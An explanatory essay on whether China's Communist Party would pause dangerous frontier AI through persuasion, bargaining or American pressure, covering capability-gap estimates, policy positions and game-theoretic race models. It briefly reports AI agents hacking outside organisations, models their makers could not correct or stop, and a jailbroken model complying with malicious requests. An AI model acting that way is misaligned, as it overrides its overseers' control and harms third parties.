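# Could the Chinese Communist Party be persuaded to pause a dangerous AI project, or would only American pressure work?

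## What is in dispute, and what would a Chinese pause mean?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the people who build these models now worry about where the work is heading. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to back international efforts to slow the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, later endorsed it. No such effort could achieve much without China, so much of the debate is about whether the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the country, would ever stop a dangerous AI project, and what would make it do so.

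One side holds that China will never stop unless it is forced to. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to this view in September 2026 when he said that America cannot pause because the Chinese won't. The other side thinks the Party might stop for its own reasons, or in exchange for American restraint. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes this case without assuming goodwill in Beijing. Its premise is that the Party cares above all about staying in power, and that a rogue AI that spread chaos across the country would threaten its rule.

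People debating an AI pause often argue about different proposals. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, parodies this. A supporter proposes a mutual, monitored agreement with China, but the opponent keeps attacking a one-sided American pause instead. The supporter lists the objections that would be worth discussing: China might not agree, it might agree and then cheat, or a pause might sacrifice too many benefits. These are separate objections, and evidence about one settles very little about the others.

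### What makes a project dangerous

People in this debate use "dangerous AI project" to mean two different things. The first is a model that its makers might be unable to correct or stop when it acts against their wishes. This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. The second is a model that obeys a user who wants to cause mass harm, for instance by crippling a power grid or making a biological weapon.

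There is also a kind of danger that works the other way for whoever owns the model. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. People who hold what they call the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it, whoever builds it. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the builder to keep control and to gain enough military power to neutralise every rival cheaply. (A more relaxed school expects AI to replace a lot of human labour without overturning the world order.)

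A warning that a Chinese project is dangerous gives the Party a reason to stop only if the danger falls on the Party itself. A leader who believes in dominance could hear the same warning and conclude that the project should go faster.

### What Washington might ask for

A pause here means that developers stop making frontier models more capable, while existing models stay in use and safety research continues. As the supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue points out, today's chatbots would keep running in both countries. Chinese models already published as "open weights", which anyone can download and run, would also keep running, and Beijing could not recall them.

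The smallest request would be to halt one project. A company that gets an alarming test result would stop training that model, which would delay that company while the rest of the industry carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this after the incidents of July 2026, and according to the Center for American Progress, they largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards.

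Asking China to halt its whole frontier effort alone is a much bigger request, since American companies would pull further ahead every month. A joint halt with the United States would remove that objection, but each government would have to trust or check the other. Some proposals soften this difficulty by making the joint halt conditional. The two governments would prepare now to carry out a halt, and would agree on the red line that would trigger it and the conditions for resuming development.

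The last possibility is to slow AI development without halting it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the usual methods, which are to limit the computing power that companies may use or to limit their use of AI to automate AI research. It distinguishes this from holding finished models back for longer safety tests. Such a delay may be worth having, but it doesn't slow development, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

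If a government refuses one of these requests, that is only weak evidence that it would refuse the others. A government that would never halt AI development unless other countries did too might still readily shut down a single project that frightened it.

### Persuasion, bargain, compellence, denial

There are four ways in which an outside power might get any of this.

Persuasion means changing what a government believes about its own risk, so that it stops for its own reasons. A smoker who quits after seeing a scan of his lungs has been persuaded in this sense. Nobody paid or threatened him, and he would quit even if all his friends kept smoking.

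In a bargain, one side restrains itself in return for the other side's restraint or some other benefit. For example, two rival shops might agree to close on Sundays. Both owners would like the day off, but neither will close alone because the other would take the customers.

Compellence means using threats or penalties to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in the 1960s to distinguish this from deterrence, which aims to keep an action from starting. A landlord who tells a tenant to give up his dog or lose the flat is practising compellence. The tenant still makes the choice, and the threat works only if he believes he can keep the flat by giving up the dog.

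Denial tries to stop a state from doing something by withholding the means. It does not change whether the state wants to do it, and the state may be able to get the means elsewhere.

Washington can use advanced chips in three of these ways, which is one reason the debate gets confused. Refusing to sell them is denial, threatening to cut off more of them unless China stops a project is compellence, and offering to sell more in return for a halt is a bargain. People tend to call all three "pressure", though only compellence and the bargain require anyone in Beijing to decide to stop.

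### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that only American pressure would work on China is making several claims at once:

1. The Party would not stop even if someone showed it that its own project was dangerous.
2. The Party would not stop in exchange for American restraint.
3. American pressure would make it stop.
4. Nothing else would.

Warnings might not persuade the Party to pause, but it could still agree to do so if the United States paused too. Its leaders might accept that a Chinese model could escape control, but expect an American one to do so sooner. (The Center for American Progress thinks it likely that they see American companies as the greater risk, since they believe they have their own companies under control.) In that case, they would keep going, because pausing alone would leave China exposed to the American model and further behind. An American pause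 would remove that reason to continue.

Chinese leaders who would shut down any AI system they could not control, whatever the United States did, might still refuse a deal with the United States to give up a system they thought was safe. They might not believe American promises, or they might not accept foreign inspectors.

Whether pressure would work is a separate question. A government that ignores warnings and rejects deals may ignore sanctions too, in which case nothing would stop it and those who advocate pressure would also be wrong. Or a government might respond to evidence, offers and threats alike, so pressure would work but wouldn't be necessary. Each of these three claims could be true or false of China regardless of the other two.

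The claim that nothing except American pressure would work can be true only if the main alternatives, persuasion and bargaining, both fail. A critic can therefore refute it by showing that the Party would stop on good evidence or for a fair trade, without having to show that chip controls are useless. Proof that chip controls are effective would show that pressure does something, but not that persuasion and bargaining would fail. Even if both did fail, something other than American pressure might still make the Party pause, such as a shortage of money or demands from other countries.

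### Who would give the order, and to whom

In China the Communist Party makes policy and the state carries it out. The Party's top leader, General Secretary Xi Jinping, heads the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which settles the largest questions in private. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the committee's decisions into rules and budgets through its ministries. The important bodies for AI include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the state planning commission, and the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees public chatbots.

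A regulator could probably stop a single project. But a national halt would affect economic growth, military power and relations with the United States, and it is hard to imagine one without Xi's personal approval. So a foreign scientist who convinces a Chinese scientist, or even a ministry, has made a start, but someone still has to persuade the few people at the top, whose deliberations outsiders cannot see.

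The order to pause would go mostly to private firms. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, divides them into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and a handful of start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. State-backed institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also train models. The distinction between private and public can be unclear. Researchers from Tsinghua, a state university, founded Z.ai in 2019, and by January 2026 it was listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

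*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A national halt would therefore take more than closing one laboratory. But the Chinese companies are fairly small. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. With chips that scarce, the number of places in China that could train a frontier model must be much smaller than the number of firms that offer one.

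### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, give or take a few months depending on the measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got similar results. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from December 2025, a gap of six months.

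Several of the newer estimates are narrower than the headlines suggest. Epoch AI has found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026, but this does not measure the gap between China and America. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind on hacking skills alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also covers only hacking skills, and its estimate is for Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3.

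Observers disagree about whether Chinese AI models are falling further behind American ones or catching up. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take hold. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the gap in benchmark scores had shrunk to 3%, from 9% in May.

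The 3% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it relies on a benchmark where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, and good models get similar scores on many such tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On a private test that requires a model to rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

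Two corrections would make the American lead larger. The first is needed because all these comparisons go by release dates, and American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this. The second is for what Chinese developers gain by following closely behind. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data once it has become cheap. ChinaTalk uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of it.

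If that is roughly right, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, without any decision in Beijing. But it would not stop China, and America could not wait indefinitely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Party will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people around Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

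A joint halt would keep China from falling further behind the United States, which is why some supporters of a pause think China has the stronger incentive to agree. But it would also keep the United States in the lead for as long as the halt lasted, and the United States would still have most of the world's computing power when it ended.

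## Why do some say China will stop only if compelled?

Some argue that China will stop only if compelled because the Communist Party has too much to gain from AI to give it up over a danger that may never come. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, describes how the Party already uses AI to censor speech, hack foreign governments and companies, and watch minorities in Xinjiang. Repression on that scale has always needed a lot of people, and stronger AI could do much of their work. China's military planners also expect AI to help them catch up with the American armed forces and eventually pass them. The army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

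Being behind gives China another reason to continue, whatever the United States does. Stopping would leave China further back if the Americans kept going, and if they stopped, continuing would let China catch up and perhaps take the lead. An agreement wouldn't change this, because a party that secretly carried on would gain the most. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly thinks the incentive to break a broad agreement to slow AI could be enormous.

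American warnings are unlikely to alter this calculation, since many people in Beijing hear them as an attempt to hold China back. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the Party-run newspaper Global Times described his plan as a way to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests and political considerations behind Anthropic's policy proposals. Some Western readers have also seen an attempt to hold China back. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* discusses a June 2026 essay in which Amodei presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

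Some also doubt that Beijing can be trusted. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies jointly accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. China's foreign ministry denied it the next day and credited the country's own technological strength, according to Soha's *Mỹ ‘sẽ không còn tương lai’ nếu thua Trung Quốc*. Anthropic also cites a smuggling case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. However, these cases concern companies and smugglers getting round American rules that Beijing never accepted, so they are weaker evidence about whether Beijing would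 keep an agreement it had signed.

If this is right, talking to the Party achieves little until America's lead becomes too large to close or China loses the chips it needs to continue. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap.

### Staying ahead without an agreement

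Treasury Secretary Bessent put this view most bluntly at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." He added that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter, including America's defence budget. The Straits Times thought he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which may explain why he asserted China's refusal without evidence. A week later, he told a House committee that it matters a great deal whether good or bad actors hold the technology, according to the Hong Kong news report *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (etnet, 2026).

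Bessent said that China wouldn't pause, but he didn't say that threats or chip controls would make it pause. These remarks therefore don't support the common claim that he thinks China will stop only under pressure. In his view, America is safe only while it stays ahead, whatever China decides. President Trump takes the same line, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Neither man rules out every kind of agreement. In November, Bessent, who handles AI relations with China, described a new dialogue in which the two governments would compare how they test advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. So the administration expects some cooperation from Beijing, but on matters that would not slow either country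 much.

### What Amodei claims about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

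He also agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons in full. The first was that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are working to prevent, such as losing control of their models. The second was that if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

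This is why he wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, and why he wants to lengthen that lead. He would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, block remote access to foreign data centres, and prevent the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his aim of a lead "as large as possible".

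His third step covers agreements of very different sizes. Kumari's list runs from a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, through testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI systems may improve their own successors. Amodei says that either each side must be able to verify an agreement thoroughly, or the agreement must be small enough that violating it would not bring an overwhelming military advantage.

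None of this is a claim that China will stop only if compelled. Amodei's chip controls are meant to deny China chips so that American companies have more time to be careful, and they would provide that time even if China never agreed to anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons, of which only the first is about China: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

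The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the remark about authoritarian states to refer to an American pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and suspects that he would not. If Amodei would reject a pause even with China on board, then China's behaviour isn't what keeps him from supporting one.

### Staying ahead to get an agreement

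Others believe that pressure could get China to negotiate. Anthropic's May paper comes closer to this view than Amodei's essays do. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and curbed distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the United States has "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

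In the paper, the hope for a long American lead rests on computing power. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites safety practices as a reason to want America to lead. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

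Anthropic gives good reasons to worry about a close race but says much less about how a large lead would produce an agreement. The paper doesn't set out what Washington would demand, threaten, or offer in return. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially if the US government held them back.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling to compel China to accept a deal that binds both countries.

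Such a threat is hard to combine with Amodei's policy. If Washington intends to keep its chip controls whatever China does, slowing down won't get them eased. The controls might still hold China back, but they would give it no reason to sign an agreement. To get one, Washington would have to threaten something else or be willing to relax some of the controls.

The "contain and verify" proposal also gives American power a large role, but for a different reason. Its premise is that building powerful AI first would not end the danger. If China later built a system that could sometimes disrupt the command of America's nuclear weapons, the threat would be serious even if the American system could disrupt China's command more reliably. The United States therefore needs China never to reach certain capabilities, and needs a way to confirm that it has stopped trying. Getting China to give up might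 take a dominant lead, which America may never have.

But China also has reason to fear what America might build, so each government has an interest in containing the other. A treaty limiting both could serve that interest, and the same verification methods would be useful before anyone had won.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would use pressure only as a last resort. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and the Party seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China down. Unlike Bessent, who takes China's refusal as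 given, Lifland would negotiate to find out whether China would refuse.

### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument with the countries swapped. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, made a similar argument in September, though he doesn't speak for the Party leadership. According to NDTV Profit, he said that China would never let any country dominate AI, and that this was why it was so committed to pushing ahead.

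If two governments each continue because the other does, they look the same as two that would never stop, so China's conduct so far is hard to interpret. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state that so readily suppresses anything it considers harmful hasn't tried to slow AI research. His example of its caution is a Chinese version of a video game trailer that blurs out smoking, dancing and cleavage. The Party may not believe in the danger, or it may believe in it but see no point in slowing down while America races on.

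The claim that China gains by continuing no matter what America does also assumes that the Party would rather win the race than have both countries stop. If the Party fears losing control of AI more than it wants the lead, it needs assurance that the Americans have stopped, which a threat would not provide.

China's rejection of American proposals doesn't show that it would stop only if compelled, because the best-known proposal, Amodei's, is a poor test. His plan would keep America ahead, keep advanced chips out of China, and invite China to cooperate only in the last of three steps. A government could reject that and still accept a halt that bound both countries equally. Washington has shown no sign of offering one. Trump opposes any slowdown, and the dialogue Bessent described doesn't cover the subject.

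A large American lead could also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or try to sabotage American AI if they thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI. They would want to act before the advantage became permanent. Both this warning and the hope that the same lead would make them negotiate are speculation about what leaders might do in a crisis. Beijing could also respond more mildly by again restricting exports of rare earths, which America needs for missiles and drones. NDTV describes this as the main constraint on tougher American measures.

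### Could the United States slow down alone?

Many who warn that China would race ahead also say that it depends on America. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier through talented staff, American chips smuggled in or used abroad, and the distillation of American models. But if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies that keep up by copying them would have less to copy.

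mtslive's *America First*, a post on the newsletter platform Substack, turns this into an argument for acting alone. If American companies extend the frontier and Chinese companies follow by learning from their models, then slowing the American companies may be enough to slow everyone. There would be no need for a treaty. Chinese companies might be racing to keep up, but that doesn't mean they could take over once the leader eased off.

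The argument's weak point is that nobody knows how much Chinese companies depend on American ones. The post describes its argument as speculation without much evidence, and calls for a measure of how much of each Chinese release derives from American models. It also notes that Chinese researchers have invented several techniques that American companies now use. A company that can invent such techniques would not simply stop advancing when it caught up.

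ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind the leader, where there is less wind. It concludes that limits on computing power would reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

Progress in AI comes from multiplying computing power. America has sixteen times as much as China, or four doublings, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose a little over three months. That is a large sacrifice for the company, but less than half of China's current seven-month lag.

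A crackdown on distillation has a drawback if America also slows down. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says its new safeguards may already have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the safeguards hold, China should fall further behind, which would give America more time. But China's progress would also depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would slow China less and use up the lead faster.

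How far America can go alone also depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both delays would be shorter than the current American lead, although the estimates are very uncertain.

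In his first essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the current lead, so he would need the chip controls to extend the lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Nobody forecasts a lead that long, so his plan depends on China's agreement.

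## Could stopping serve the Party's own interests?

Whether China would agree to a halt depends partly on what the Party thinks it would lose by carrying on. If its leaders want above all to keep power, as the Center for American Progress assumes, they have a reason not to build an AI system that nobody could correct or switch off, even if no foreign government asked them to stop.

The best-known advocate of this argument is Max Tegmark, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) describes a "suicide race" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks both sides would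 lose if either built AGI, because companies are much closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reproduces a 2024 CNBC interview in which Tegmark applied the argument to China. He said the Chinese government would have reason not to build AGI even if America didn't exist, because it wants to stay in control, so the United States doesn't need to persuade it. He expects each government to impose safety standards on its own companies for its own protection, as governments already do with medicines and aircraft. The two governments would then share an interest in making everyone else comply.

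Stopping would be a smaller sacrifice for the Party than giving up AI. Tegmark would let companies go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which does particular jobs under human control, and he puts today's military AI in that category. Developers would have to delay only the systems they could not show were controllable. But companies don't build the two kinds separately. A frontier model that writes software and runs experiments is both a very useful tool and a step towards AGI, so a regulator would have to decide which of a single company's products to allow.

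### Musk's warning to Chinese officials

Tegmark supports his argument with a story he heard from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. Musk said that in early 2023 he told senior Chinese officials that if AGI were built, the superintelligence would control China instead of the Communist Party. Some of them reacted strongly, as if the thought were new, and less than a month later China issued its first AI regulations.

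The anecdote is unconfirmed. Tegmark was retelling someone else's account of a private meeting, and CNBC contacted China's foreign ministry and Tesla but published no confirmation from either.

Musk's own statements support part of it. A few days after visiting China at the end of May 2023, he said he had discussed the risks of AI with the senior leadership and understood that China would start regulating it, according to The Korea Times (2023). Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, reports that in July Musk said he had warned the leaders that a superintelligence could usurp the Party's power, and that he thought the warning "resonated". Fortune (2023) reports that he told a meeting at the US Senate in September that he had raised the subject.

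The dates don't fit Tegmark's version. China published its rules on generative AI in mid-July, about six weeks after Musk's visit, but the regulator had released a draft in April, before he arrived. Musk also has reason to speak well of Beijing, since Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. He admitted to "some vested interests in China", as Edgerton reported in the Deccan Herald, and Congressman Mike Gallagher told him he doubted Beijing would be a constructive partner. At most, the story suggests that some officials took the argument seriously, which is far short of stopping a project.

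### When would a self-interested state pause?

Tegmark's argument leaves out what China expects America to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when this expectation matters.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead and one behind. Each chooses once, to race or to pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence eventually, but it moves more slowly because it takes every precaution. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that no one will be able to control the result. The 15% figure is informed by surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

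Winning safely is worth 1. Coming second is worth 1 minus W, the winner's advantage. If the winner takes everything, W is 1 and the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, both states suffer a loss, C, whichever of them built the system. C is the key variable, and it can be much larger than 1, because a state may lose far more by being destroyed than it would gain from supremacy.

The authors then work out how large C must be before pausing is the better choice. For the state that is behind, when its rival has already paused, the condition is:

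C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ is uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

Depending on C and on the gap between the states, the model gives four outcomes:

- If C is low, both states race, even if they know that the race may end in ruin.
- If the leader fears catastrophe more than it fears being overtaken, it may pause while the state behind it races to catch up.
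- With a higher C, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it doesn't.
- If C is very high, both pause.

Suppose that the winner takes everything, that σ is 0.1 (the paper's low value) and that neither state is ahead. By the formula, a state then does better to pause alongside a rival that has paused if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. To pause while the rival races, it would have to think losing control almost nine times as bad.

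In this model, the American plan to lengthen its lead would, if it worked, make China harder to bring into a joint pause. As the lead grows and P rises towards certainty, the threshold for the state behind climbs from 1.6 to about 4.2. A state that is far behind will almost certainly lose if it is careful, so it gives up little by hurrying. A longer lead would also make America more willing to pause, because America would probably win even at the slower pace.

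The model can't show whether leaders fear losing control enough for a pause to be in their state's interest. The paper argues that this fear is growing, but its evidence is mostly Western, such as the 2023 open letter, American opinion polls, and an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked. This evidence reveals little about the Party's own fears. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at Tegmark's institute.

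Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion by correcting the case for racing. In the uncorrected version, a state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

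The authors think a race would be worse than its supporters admit, so they cut the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1. Hurried developers would have less time for safety research, and a government that expected to lose might start a war. They also cut the score for one side racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation would reduce the danger further and might make war less likely.

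With these scores, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it still does better to race, scoring 1 instead of 0. The paper doesn't address what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. It argues that no government can be certain of that, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China still does not appear to be racing to AGI. Those who disagree can point to Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan doesn't show what the Party leadership has decided.

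### A worked illustration

A simpler example shows how much depends on the size of the danger. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government gains 10 if its country has the most powerful AI and loses 10 if its country is left behind. If the two countries stay level, each government gets 0. In a catastrophe, each loses 100. The chance of catastrophe is p if one country races and q if both do.

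If p is 2% and China races alone, it has a 98% chance of +10 and a 2% chance of −100, for an average of 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. If it stops while America races, it has a 98% chance of −10 and the same 2% chance of −100, for an average of −9.8 − 2 = −11.8. If both race and q is 3%, each has a 97% chance of staying level, which is worth 0, and a 3% chance of −100, for an average of −3.

The table gives the value to China of each choice at three levels of danger. America's values are the same with the countries swapped.

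| Danger | America stops, China stops | America stops, China races | America races, China stops | America races, China races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 3% | 0 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −3 |
| p = 10%, q = 15% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −15 |
| p = 10%, q = 25% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −25 |

At 2% and 3%, China does better by racing, whatever America does. If America stops, China gets 7.8 by racing and 0 by stopping. If America races, China gets −3 by racing and −11.8 by stopping. The same is true for America, so both race and each gets −3, although each would get 0 if both stopped.

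If the risk is 10% when one side races and 15% when both do, China's best choice depends on what America does. If America stops, China should stop too, because racing alone now has a value of −1 (9 from the likely lead, minus 10 for the danger). If America races, China should race too, because racing has a value of −15 and stopping has a value of −19.

At 10% and 25%, China should stop even if America carries on, because joining the race (−25) would be worse than being left behind (−19).

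Tegmark's remark that China would refrain even if America didn't exist holds in both cases where p is 10%. But if China expected America to race, it would race too at 10% and 15%. In this example, China would stop alone only if its own racing added enough to the danger America was already creating to outweigh the loss of 10 from being left behind.

So a greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily make a country stop alone. If the chance of catastrophe were 50% whether one country raced or both did, China would lose 55 on average by stopping while America raced and 50 by racing too, so it would still race.

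The fear does make a deal much easier. If the chances are 10% and 15%, China should stop only if it is more than 80% sure that America will stop. If both chances are 50%, it needs to be only a little more than 10% sure.

### What persuasion, a bargain and pressure would each change

Persuasion changes what Chinese leaders believe p and q to be. If they believed 2% and 3%, a test result that convinced them of 10% and 25% would make them stop without anything from Washington. A result that convinced them of 10% and 15% would only make them willing to stop if America stopped too.

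A bargain changes what each side expects of the other. At 10% and 15%, two governments that trusted each other could agree to stop, and neither would want to break the agreement, because racing alone is worth less than stopping together. At 2% and 3%, a promise would not be enough, because each would gain 7.8 by breaking it even if the other kept its word.

Washington can change the payoffs by threatening a penalty for racing. If China's leaders put the two probabilities at 2% and 3%, the penalty must exceed 8.8 to make China stop while America races, and 7.8 if America stops too. At 10% and 15%, it must exceed 4 if America races, but no penalty is needed if America stops.

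These methods can work together. Evidence might raise Chinese leaders' estimate from 2% to 10%, and they would then accept a deal they would have broken before. Offering chips in return for a halt changes the payoffs as well as the expectations. Both governments also need to see the danger. If China believes 10% and 15% but America believes 2% and 3%, America will race, and China will race because it expects America to. Persuading Beijing would then achieve little until Washington also saw the danger.

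### Would leaders believe in the danger?

All this assumes that Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is reasonably likely. They may think the risk is small, or that their engineers can manage it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told CNBC that she would not count on the Party's fear of losing power to hold back Chinese AI. People once predicted that the internet would threaten the Party, and they were wrong. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do at home.

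This is a plausible forecast of what the leaders will believe, since a party that brought the internet under control may well expect to do the same with AI. But the comparison is weaker evidence that they would be right. The Party censors the internet by giving orders to companies and people who obey them, whereas an AI that escaped its control would no longer obey its orders.

Another reason for doubt, according to Rendall and colleagues, is that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it doesn't exist yet and they have no experience of it. Dismissing it has become harder since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents attacked an outside company. But Chinese officials could take that attack as proof that American companies are careless. They would find it harder to explain away a similar failure in a Chinese laboratory. Chinese leaders' statements about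 the danger are better evidence of their beliefs than any of this reasoning.

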